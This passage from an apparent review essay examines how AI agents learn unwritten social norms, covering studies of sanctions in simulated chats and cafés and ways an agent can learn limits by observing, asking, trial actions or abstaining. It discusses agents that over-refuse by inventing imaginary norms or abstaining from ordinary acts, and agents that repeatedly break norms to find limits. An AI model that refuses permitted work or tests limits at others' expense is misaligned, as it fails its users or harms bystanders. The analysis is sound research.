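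### Silence as the sanction

*Reading the Room* (Wynn, Satija and colleagues, 2026) uses a sanction that is harder to interpret than a red cross, which points to one person at one moment. A newcomer discusses difficult exam questions with two established agents. If its message follows the community's norm, they share their reasoning, which helps it get the right answer. Otherwise they reply "No response," so the newcomer can tell that something was wrong with its message, but not what.

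The 48 norms concerned the form of the messages. A message might have to contain a smiley, open with "Great question!", be exactly three paragraphs long, or use the invented word "drendal" instead of "and". The newcomer was a small model, Gemma 3 4B, and the established agents were both GPT-5 Nano.

The newcomer rarely followed the norms when it had only a record of earlier discussions to learn from, and substituting Claude Sonnet made little difference. However, its instructions did not mention a norm and only told it to find constructive ways of restarting the discussion if the others would not engage. An agent in Li and colleagues' café has to write down a belief about the norm at every step, so it is at least prompted to look for one. Users of an office assistant are unlikely to give it that much help.

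Wynn and colleagues then tried several designs of what they call a normative module, a second language model that rewrites the newcomer's message before the others see it. The module helped considerably, but the results depended heavily on the norm and on the model inside the module. Averaged over the main designs, agents complied about 61 per cent of the time with norms that required inserting a symbol or fixed phrase, but only 17 per cent of the time with norms that required an exact count. Some of these failures probably had nothing to do with learning, since a model may infer that a message must contain "true" exactly twice and still miscount.

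### Did the sanctioned examples help?

Two of the modules differ in whether they use negative examples. Infer + Edit uses only messages from the established agents, all of which comply with the norm. It infers a rule from them and edits the newcomer's message to fit. The Contrastive module also uses messages that received a refusal, and tries to find what separates them from the compliant ones.

With Infer + Edit, the newcomer followed the norm 5.9 per cent of the time when the module used Qwen3 8B, 11.9 per cent with GPT-5 Nano and 63.3 per cent with Gemma 4 31B. The Contrastive module was less consistent, learning some norms extremely well and never following others. It also copied fewer irrelevant habits than Infer + Edit did, as we would expect if refusals help a learner tell norms from habits.

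But the two modules received very different instructions, so we can't attribute the difference to the negative examples. Infer + Edit only had to summarise the "normative criteria" in a sentence or two. The Contrastive module was told that the norm might be a required symbol, a formatting convention or some other silly rule. It had to find the simplest rule that fitted, and later check that rule against every example.

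The Contrastive module's instructions for editing messages called for plain text with no special characters, even though many of the norms required a symbol or an emoji. This may explain some of its complete failures. With Qwen3 8B, for example, it never followed a norm requiring a star emoji, although it followed one requiring a star symbol 79 per cent of the time.

A third module, Theory of Mind, also compares the newcomer's messages with those of the established agents and estimates what each of these agents takes the norm to be. On six norms with Qwen3 8B, it followed the norm 20.0 per cent of the time, against 2.1 per cent for Infer + Edit. The standard error was nearly 15 percentage points. The result suggests that negative examples may help, but the module also made five calls to the language model for each update instead of one, and its prompts described the norm as a surface convention.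 To isolate the value of negative examples, researchers would need to run the same module twice with identical instructions, once with the refused messages and once without them.

The refused messages were imperfect negative examples anyway. A small model wrote them and a different model wrote the compliant ones, so the two sets probably differed in length, tone and quality as well as in whether they followed the norm. A refused message that matched a compliant one except for the missing smiley would have been far more informative.

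Direct Edit, the module that followed norms most often overall (61.4 per cent), saw no refused messages and did not try to state a rule. It rewrites the newcomer's message to resemble the established agents' messages. Like the learner in Kleinberg and Mullainathan's theorem, it can produce acceptable messages without identifying the norm. Because it copies everything, it will usually copy whatever the norm requires.

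### Copying habits along with norms

Copying everything is a problem when people have habits that no norm requires, because the agent copies those too. This is over-imitation, as in the children who tapped the box. Wynn and colleagues gave the established agents some habits, such as using a particular word or symbol, and never refused a newcomer for leaving these out. The modules that followed the norm most often also copied the most habits, and many copied the habits more often than they followed the norm.

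In one case, the norm required a lightning-bolt symbol. The Theory of Mind module's description of the norm correctly included the symbol but also added a star, the word "side" and the invented word "velmish". In another case, the norm required a star, and the Contrastive module inferred that every message had to contain "velmish".

The evidence is weakest for Direct Edit, because the researchers told it to make the message consistent with the patterns in the transcripts, and it copied the habits as instructed. The Contrastive and Theory of Mind modules were told to find the simplest rule that explained the refusals, so their over-imitation is a more serious failure.

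Agents did not need negative examples to avoid mistaking one agent's habit for a norm in the cases Wynn and colleagues describe. If one established agent writes in lower case and the other does not, and both remain in the discussion, lower case cannot be the norm. The second agent's messages are positive examples that refute the stricter rule. GPT-5.6 Sol ignored the same kind of evidence in the café, the 173 unpunished moves.

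Wynn and colleagues next gave over-imitation a drawback. They limited the newcomer to 200 words and gave the established agents long-winded habits, such as opening with a Shakespearean sonnet or setting out at least twelve numbered steps. They told both the newcomer and its module about the limit. Children copy fewer useless steps when copying has a drawback, but here both accuracy and norm-following fell steeply for nearly every module. With Gemma 4 31B, the strongest model, both fell by more than half.

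Wynn and colleagues infer that the agents kept copying and ran out of room for the norm and the answer. This is plausible, particularly as the drop was largest for the modules that had over-imitated most before. But the habits that took up more room were also more conspicuous, and a module might more readily take a sonnet at the top of a message for a norm than a stray star.

### Why do the two studies disagree about imitation?

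Li and colleagues ran a similar check and reached a more favourable conclusion. They gave all the other customers in the café an irrelevant habit, such as pausing after every move or always leaving by the same door. GPT-5.6 Sol kept a perfect score on six of the eight norms and never mistook the habit for the norm. They concluded that imitation does not generally explain the model's success.

This was an easy test, because GPT-5.6 Sol already had a perfect score on all eight norms. These norms were far from typical, since it had failed more than half of all its café episodes. An agent that finds a norm easy to identify has less reason to be distracted by a habit. Even so, GPT-5.6 Sol did worse on two of the eight. One of these norms forbade leaving by the bottom door, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other customers' pauses as evidence of rules about queueing and right of way.

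The models and sanctions also differed. GPT-5.6 Sol is a leading model, while the modules in the discussion experiments ran on smaller ones. A red cross appears on a particular customer just after a particular move, so it has few possible causes. A refusal applies to a whole message, and any feature of that message might have caused it.

The researchers also measured different things. Wynn and colleagues counted every copied habit, even when the newcomer also followed the norm. Li and colleagues checked whether the newcomer still completed its errands without a breach, so a newcomer that needlessly paused after every move could pass if it finished in time. The results are therefore compatible, since an agent may identify the norm and also copy habits unrelated to it. The spurious rules in Opus 5's final beliefs suggest that leading models are prone to something similar.

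### Norms in group chats

*SCENE* (Jacniacki and Bilski, 2026) uses norms that real groups might have. An agent joins a simulated group chat whose other members all follow a hidden norm. For example, a group of friends might respond to bad news with dark jokes and find open sympathy awkward. If the agent breaks the norm, the others may tell it directly, react with an eye-roll, parody its message, change the subject or carry on as if it had not spoken.

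The 14 norms form seven opposing pairs. For example, one group expects dark humour while another expects sympathy, and one wants an emoji while another wants a written reply. A model that behaves the same way in every group will do well with one norm in each pair and badly with the other. Jacniacki and Bilski ran 1,000 chats of up to eight turns with each of six models.

| Model | Sanctioned chats in which it corrected itself | Correlation between compliant examples seen and later breaches |
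|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 84.3% | −0.33 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 79.7% | −0.24 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 71.9% | −0.05 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 65.7% | −0.04 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 62.3% | −0.02 |
| Mistral Medium 3.1 | 57.6% | 0.01 |

The models corrected themselves more often after a direct complaint (80.4 per cent) than after mockery (61.4 per cent). An apology counted as a correction, so the figures are a better measure of whether an agent notices disapproval than of whether it learns the norm. The stronger models drew sanctions almost as often as the weaker ones. About 550 of Opus 4.7's 1,000 chats included a sanction, compared with about 570 of Mistral's.

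The correlations suggest that two of the models, Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, learned something from watching others comply. The more often they had seen others follow the norm before they first broke it, the smaller the share of their later actions that were breaches. The effect is modest and could have another cause. Examples accumulate as a chat goes on, so an agent that first breaks the norm late will have seen more of them. It may have gone that long without a breach because it already had some idea of the norm.

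The opposing pairs showed that the models had strong defaults. They complied 99.3 per cent of the time when the group used first names and other informal address, but 64.3 per cent when it used formal address. Every model showed this bias. If Jacniacki and Bilski had tested only the informal groups, the models would have appeared to learn the norm almost perfectly, when they may just have been behaving as usual. An observer of the regulars at tables 1 to 8 faces the same problem.

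The chats are synthetic, and the same model, Gemini 3 Flash, wrote the scenarios, played the other members and judged the results. Jacniacki and Bilski warn that Gemini 3 Flash may favour Gemini 3.1 Pro. The norms are plausible, but no real group had to accept the agent's behaviour.

### How much do artificial norms tell us about real ones?

With an artificial norm, researchers can separate what an agent learns from what it already knew. If an agent queues in a zigzag because everyone else does, it almost certainly learned this in the simulated café, since it can't have read about the norm beforehand. The researchers also know whether each act is permitted, with more certainty than anyone could have about an office. Arbitrary norms are realistic too, since real communities have them about dress and greetings, and they may help newcomers learn how a community enforces its rules.

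But most real norms resemble others that a model has read about, and many have a purpose. An assistant that finds a quiet room empty every Friday might guess that people pray there, and ask. It would have no similar basis for guessing that customers in orange shirts must leave by the left-hand door. Tests with arbitrary norms may therefore underestimate how well agents would do in an ordinary workplace. Prior knowledge can also mislead an agent, though, as the models' preference for informal address shows.

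In other respects the tests are too easy. The members of these simulated communities all use the same definition of the norm, which usually stays fixed and applies to every case, whereas Garfinkel's chess opponents had to decide on the spot what they thought of a new move. The simulated communities also react to breaches far more often than most real ones do. Every breach in the café drew a red cross, and other members showed disapproval at least once in more than 99 per cent of the group chats in which the agent broke the norm. Strangers in New York objected to a lone queue-jumper only 54 per cent of the time.

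Breaches also do little harm in the simulations. Claude Opus 5 could break the café's norm repeatedly during its 200 steps and lose only points. An office assistant that also learns mainly from its own breaches will have to interrupt people's prayers at least once to find out that it shouldn't, and those people may be too polite to object.

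## How can an agent learn where a limit lies without causing harm?

The assistant could learn not to interrupt people's prayers by seeing somebody else make that mistake, or by asking first. Its developers could also train it on invented breaches. Failing that, it could try a small action that it can undo, or avoid doing anything it has never seen anyone do.

### Watching other people get into trouble

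An observer can learn from a breach without committing it, as long as somebody reacts. *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions* (Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues, 2021) describes simulated agents that learn this way. The agents can punish one another by zapping them with a beam, and all of them can see a shared record of who zapped whom and in what circumstances. If an agent is in range of another and doesn't zap it, that counts as approval. Each agent trains a classifier on these events to predict what the group would disapprove of, and has a built-in motivation to punish accordingly. In two simulated collective action problems, groups of these agents developed norms that reduced free-riding.

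Vinitsky and colleagues suggest that vehicles could share a database of honks to adapt to the driving customs of each city. A driver within earshot who doesn't honk would count as approving. But drivers also honk to warn of danger, and silence is often a poor sign of approval. In Milgram's queues, the rate of objections to a lone intruder fell from 54 to 5 per cent when two confederates stood by without objecting. A classifier that predicts the most likely response would label the same intrusion a breach without the confederates and acceptable with them.

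Agents built on language models may not need a special classifier. *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (2026) treats a sanction as information that enters an actor's context and makes some acts less likely. An assistant that reads "Please don't book that room on Fridays" in a message to someone else could follow that request immediately, without first being penalized itself. But current models make limited use of such evidence, since the agents in Li and colleagues' café learned less from other customers' breaches than from their own.

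Serious breaches may also be too rare for an observer to see many. Hadfield-Menell, Andrus and Hadfield (2018), in *Legible Normativity for AI Alignment*, argue that "silly" rules can help. They call a rule important if following it directly benefits somebody else, as with a speed limit, and silly if it doesn't, as with most dress codes. People may still care deeply about a silly rule and punish those who break it.

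One example is the Awá, a hunter-gatherer people in Brazil, whose men spend four hours or more a day making and mending arrows. They use only dark feathers, smoke every part of the arrow over a grill, and carry far more arrows than they need. On nine foraging trips they took 402 arrows and used nine, and they shot most of their game with a shotgun. A program that learned arrow-making from them, but kept only the steps that make an arrow work, would drop much of this and break the group's norms. The evidence that these are norms is the treatment of one man whose arrows have bright feathers and are 2.3 metres long, when other men's are at most 1.7 metres. The others mock him, and he is the only man who doesn't socialise with the rest of the village.

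An observer can learn from his arrows without anyone being hurt. But they differ in both length and colour, and the mockery alone doesn't show whether people mind the length, the colour or both. The ethnographers could explain the feathers because they knew that the Awá associate bright colours with spirits and ancestors.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues then simulated groups of 100 agents to find out what purpose silly rules might serve. Whenever a rule comes up, an outsider breaks it unless the bystander punishes breaches. If the rule is important, the victim gains a point when the bystander is a punisher and loses one otherwise. If the rule is silly, the victim neither gains nor loses points but still learns whether the bystander is a punisher. Membership is worthwhile only if more than half the members are punishers, and agents can leave if they think there are too few.

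In one test, 60 per cent of the members were punishers, but the agents had become unsure of this. When nine in ten interactions involved a silly rule that was easy to enforce, about three-quarters of the groups lasted 250 time steps, with 50 members on average. Where silly rules were less common, even the groups that survived lost most of their members. In another test, only 40 per cent were punishers, so staying was a mistake, and the groups with many silly rules broke up sooner.

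The agents benefit from more observations. Starting from even odds, they need about 35 observations on average to tell, with 95 per cent confidence, a group with 60 per cent punishers from one with 40 per cent. Somebody has something to lose on all 35 occasions if every rule is important, but on only three or four if nine in ten rules are silly.

These simulated agents know all the rules from the start and learn only how reliably the group enforces them. A newcomer who doesn't know the rules needs the same information to interpret a lack of objections. Suppose colleagues tease nine out of ten people who wear shorts to the office, and object to other breaches just as often. If somebody does something new and nobody objects, an observer who thought it 50 per cent likely to be forbidden should lower that estimate to 9 per cent.

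The assumption that people are equally ready to object is doubtful. Emerson pointed out that people object more easily when it doesn't require anything drastic, so the figure for shorts may be too high for norms that are awkward to enforce. It may not apply in another country either, because the informal rules about how to enforce norms vary substantially between societies, according to *Individuals adapt how they punish social norm violations through social observation*.

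### The taboo berries

Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2022), in *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents*, tested whether a harmless rule can help agents learn an important one. Eight simulated agents looked for berries worth four points each. Pink berries were poisonous, but the poison took effect only after 100 steps, when it cut the value of later berries to one point. By then an agent had eaten many other berries, and without any rules the agents never learned that the pink ones had caused the loss.

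In a second version, pink berries are taboo. If an agent eats one, the others see it change colour and can zap it. The offender then loses 35 points and the punisher gains 15, whereas an agent that zaps an innocent one loses 20. The agents now learned to avoid the poisonous berries, because the penalty could come soon after eating one.

In a third version, a harmless berry was also taboo, and the agents learned to avoid the poisonous one faster and more thoroughly. Köster and colleagues attribute this to the extra practice the agents got at punishing, because two taboos produced more offenders early in training. As the agents got better at punishing, breaking either taboo brought a faster and more certain penalty. Later in training, agents with two taboos ate fewer taboo berries in total than agents with only one.

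The harmless taboo also had a drawback, since every punishment reduces the group's total reward. That total was significantly higher with two taboos in only three of the ten training periods, all in the middle of training, and one of these differences is no longer significant after correcting for ten comparisons.

These agents also learned to comply by breaking taboos and getting zapped themselves. The experiment therefore doesn't test whether a newcomer could learn a community's norms just by watching, though it does support the idea that harmless rules can make a community better at enforcing its norms.

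### Asking about a proposed act

An assistant can also ask before it acts. A general question such as "What are the rules about meeting rooms?" will mostly get the written rules, because people often can't state their tacit norms. But they can usually judge a particular case. Garfinkel's chess opponents couldn't say which rule he had broken, but they readily told him to stop. Judging a case is easier because a person only has to imagine it and notice whether he minds, whereas stating a norm requires him to sum up all the cases it covers, including ones that have never come up.

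A better question is therefore "May I book the fourth-floor room for a sales meeting on Friday at two?" The answer is a labelled example, and the assistant gets it before the meeting disturbs anyone. If the answer is just "no", the assistant still doesn't know whether the problem is the room, the day, the noise or the visitors.

Wynn and colleagues suggest that agents need to work out whether a message would still have drawn a sanction without a particular feature, and people can answer such questions directly. If exactly one of a plan's ten features is the reason for a refusal, the assistant can find it in at most four questions by changing half of the remaining candidates each time and asking again. Most people would give the reason well before the fourth question.

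GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate in the simulated café more than doubled when Li and colleagues told it the norm, which suggests how much an agent could gain from learning where a limit lies. This probably overestimates the gain, because the model received an exact statement of the rule, which people who follow a tacit norm can seldom give.

The person who answers may also be wrong. Suppose the assistant thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that the Friday booking is unacceptable. It asks a colleague who says "go ahead" 95 per cent of the time when a booking is fine, and 20 per cent of the time when it isn't, because she doesn't know every arrangement in the building. Her go-ahead should lower the estimate to 5 per cent. Somebody who knows nothing about the room would say "go ahead" equally often in both cases, so his answer should leave the estimate at 20 per cent. The people most likely to know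 are those who use the room on Fridays, but the assistant may not be able to identify them without already knowing about the arrangement it is asking about.

Questions take up people's time, and too many of them can be a breach. Garfinkel's students upset their friends by asking them to clarify ordinary remarks, and an assistant that asked permission to answer each email would soon be unwelcome. A question can also create a rule. A manager who has never considered whether people may eat lunch in a meeting room may give a cautious "no" when asked, and the staff will lose a freedom that had caused no trouble.

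### Inventing breaches for training

Developers can create the negative examples that a record lacks. In an early case, Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale (*ChauffeurNet*, 2018) trained a program to drive by imitation and found that 30 million examples were not enough for complex situations. Recordings of good driving seldom show a car about to mount the kerb, so a program that only imitates them has little chance to learn how serious this is or how to recover. The researchers added altered examples and penalised the program for undesirable events as well as for departing from the recorded driving. The program then handled complex situations in simulation and drove a real car.

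The designers could do this because they already knew which events were undesirable. A developer who doesn't know about the Friday prayers could only by accident invent a sales meeting that interrupts them, and wouldn't know to label it as a breach.

Inventing examples is more useful for acts that people have never thought of but would immediately recognise as wrong, such as reserving every room for a year. A developer who thinks of this can easily find out that the staff would object, and add it to the training data with hundreds of variations.

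One of Li and colleagues' training exercises is a recent version of this. The norm is built into their simulator, so it can show a model another customer's proposed move and label it as a breach or as permitted. The exercise did little to improve a small model's success in the café, even when combined with practice at choosing moves. It was also a fairly easy test of whether the skill carried over, because the researchers trained separately on each family of norms and tested on new norms from the same family. For instance, after practising with some shapes of queue, the model faced others.

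A language model could generate examples of breaches more cheaply than people could, but it would label them according to its own estimate of the norm. The four models that Eriksson and colleagues tested all rated everyday conduct as less acceptable than people did, so their examples of breaches would probably include acts that people don't mind.

The training text may also be out of date. *The seven troubles with norm-compliant robots* discusses programs that learn norms from children's stories, and warns that stories only ten years old may reflect parenting norms that have since gone out of fashion. People could correct many of these errors by labelling the invented cases themselves. This would mean asking them about many proposed acts in advance, and it would still miss any act that neither they nor the model came up with.

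### Trying something small

An agent can also produce negative examples by its own actions. It might do slightly more than it has seen others do, watch for a reaction, and undo the act if anyone objects. For example, the assistant could put a provisional hold on the fourth-floor room a week in advance and notify the staff, so that anyone who minds can object before the meeting.

Simulated agents learn from their own breaches, as those in the café did. But Köster and colleagues point out that this learning is slow and difficult when punishment is late or uncertain, as it often is among people.

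An agent that repeats an act until somebody objects will commit about two breaches on average if people object to 54 per cent of breaches, and twenty if they object to 5 per cent. A company that installed the assistant in 10,000 offices and let it test one forbidden act this way in each would be responsible for between about 19,000 and 200,000 breaches.

Reactions to a machine may be especially hard to interpret. Staff who find an odd booking may assume that the software is faulty, delete it and say nothing. The assistant would see only a cancellation, which could mean that it had broken a norm or that somebody had tidied the calendar. Thirty of Garfinkel's players made a similar allowance to that of the staff when they decided that noughts and crosses had turned into some new game.

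An agent's mistakes can also harm other people. In Li and colleagues' simulation, the weaker models lengthened other customers' routes and reduced their rewards, though clumsy movement and collisions probably account for part of this.

Undoing an act doesn't always undo its effects. The assistant can cancel a booking, but if ten visitors have already walked in on people at prayer, the cancellation comes too late. If it sends a confidential figure to the wrong person and recalls the message, that person may still remember the figure. The provisional hold is a better test because the staff can object before anything happens to them.

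Testing limits also raises the question of consent. Garfinkel's students did not ask their families before behaving like lodgers. An employer could ask the staff whether the assistant may test limits, but a manager's permission wouldn't be consent from the people who pray in the room, and the assistant doesn't yet know that they exist.

Asking people in advance may change how they react. This would have been a serious problem for Garfinkel, who needed surprise to expose expectations that people couldn't describe. It matters less for an assistant, which only needs to know whether people mind. The assistant can ask by announcing what it is about to do and giving them time to refuse.

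An agent also has to decide when to try something and when to keep watching. Wynn and colleagues had their newcomer only observe in some randomly chosen rounds, and left a more adaptive strategy to future work.

### When to leave an unfamiliar act alone

Often the assistant has seen no relevant sanction, has nobody to ask and has no safe way to experiment. It then needs a default for unfamiliar acts. It can weigh the possible harm of each act against the possible benefit, rather than applying natural liberty or residual prohibition to all of them.

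Let p be the probability that an act is forbidden. Let B be the benefit of doing it if it is permitted, and H the harm of doing it if it is forbidden. Abstaining yields nothing, while acting yields on average

(1 − p)B − pH.

Suppose an action has probability p of crossing a limit, with a benefit B if it doesn't and a harm H if it does. Its expected value, (1 − p)B − pH, is positive only if p is less than B/(B + H), so the agent should abstain when p is above that threshold. If H is 100 and B is 1, the threshold is 1/101, or about 1 per cent.

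The last two columns of the table show how many times the agent would need to see someone else do the act without objection before doing it itself. The numbers hold if the agent starts from even odds, people never object to permitted acts, and the occasions are independent.

| Harm, as a multiple of the benefit | Abstain if the probability of a prohibition is above | Occasions needed if people object to 54% of breaches | Occasions needed if people object to 5% of breaches |
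|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.1% | 3 | 45 |
| 100 | 0.99% | 6 | 90 |
| 1,000 | 0.10% | 9 | 135 |

The threshold can prevent a lot of harm even if the agent knows very little. Suppose an assistant is considering 1,000 unfamiliar acts, of which 20 are forbidden, and can't tell which. With the same H and B, doing them all would produce 980 units of benefit and 2,000 of harm, so doing nothing is better, although it makes the assistant useless.

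The agent would do much better if it could tell the doubtful acts from the ordinary ones. Suppose it can separate 900 ordinary acts, of which only two are forbidden, from 100 doubtful ones, of which 18 are forbidden. The chance that an act is forbidden is about 0.2 per cent in the first group and 18 per cent in the second. The agent should do the 900 ordinary acts, for a net gain of 698, and leave the other 100 alone.

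A cautious agent that has no way to sort new acts will soon stop acting, because every act is new if we describe it in enough detail. Perhaps nobody has ever booked room 3 for seven people to discuss the March budget at ten past two. The agent must know that most of these details don't matter, and it can't learn that only from a record of people complying. Imaginary norms make the problem worse. The newcomer in Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's simulation accepted more imaginary norms than real ones, so it would have refused to do many things that nobody minded.

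An agent that can ask needs to abstain much less often. Suppose a question takes 0.05 units of somebody's time and always gets the right answer. With H at 100 and B at 1, the agent should act without asking only if p is below 0.05 per cent, and abstain without asking only if p is above 95 per cent. Between those values, it should ask. But an unreliable answer may not be enough. After the colleague's go-ahead, there was still a 5 per cent chance that the Friday booking was unacceptable, which is five times the threshold of about 1 per cent for choosing between acting and abstaining.

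The agent also needs a reasonable estimate of the harm. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn that an AI system may treat every rule it sees enforced as equally important, and so cut back equally on all of them when it can't follow them all. The same mistake would distort the threshold. If the worst likely outcome is that a colleague teases the user about an email's sign-off, H may be no larger than B, and the agent can go ahead unless the act is more likely than not to be forbidden.

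Doing nothing can also cause harm. If that harm is O, the threshold rises to (B + O)/(B + H). Suppose a job candidate is waiting in reception, and leaving her without a room would do 5 units of harm. The assistant should then accept a risk of up to 6/101, or about 6 per cent.

All of these figures are for an act the agent will do only once. If the sales team wants the fourth-floor room for 200 Fridays, one trial could be worth much more than a single booking. If somebody is certain to object the first time a prohibited booking is made, the trial risks 100 units of harm for the chance of gaining 200, so it is worthwhile unless the probability of a prohibition is more than two-thirds. An assistant that always abstains would miss the opportunity.

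But the sales team would get the 200 units, while the people who pray in the room would bear the harm, and nobody has asked them whether they accept the risk. If they are so polite that they object to only one interruption in twenty, the assistant will interrupt them about twenty times before it learns to stop, doing them 2,000 units of harm.
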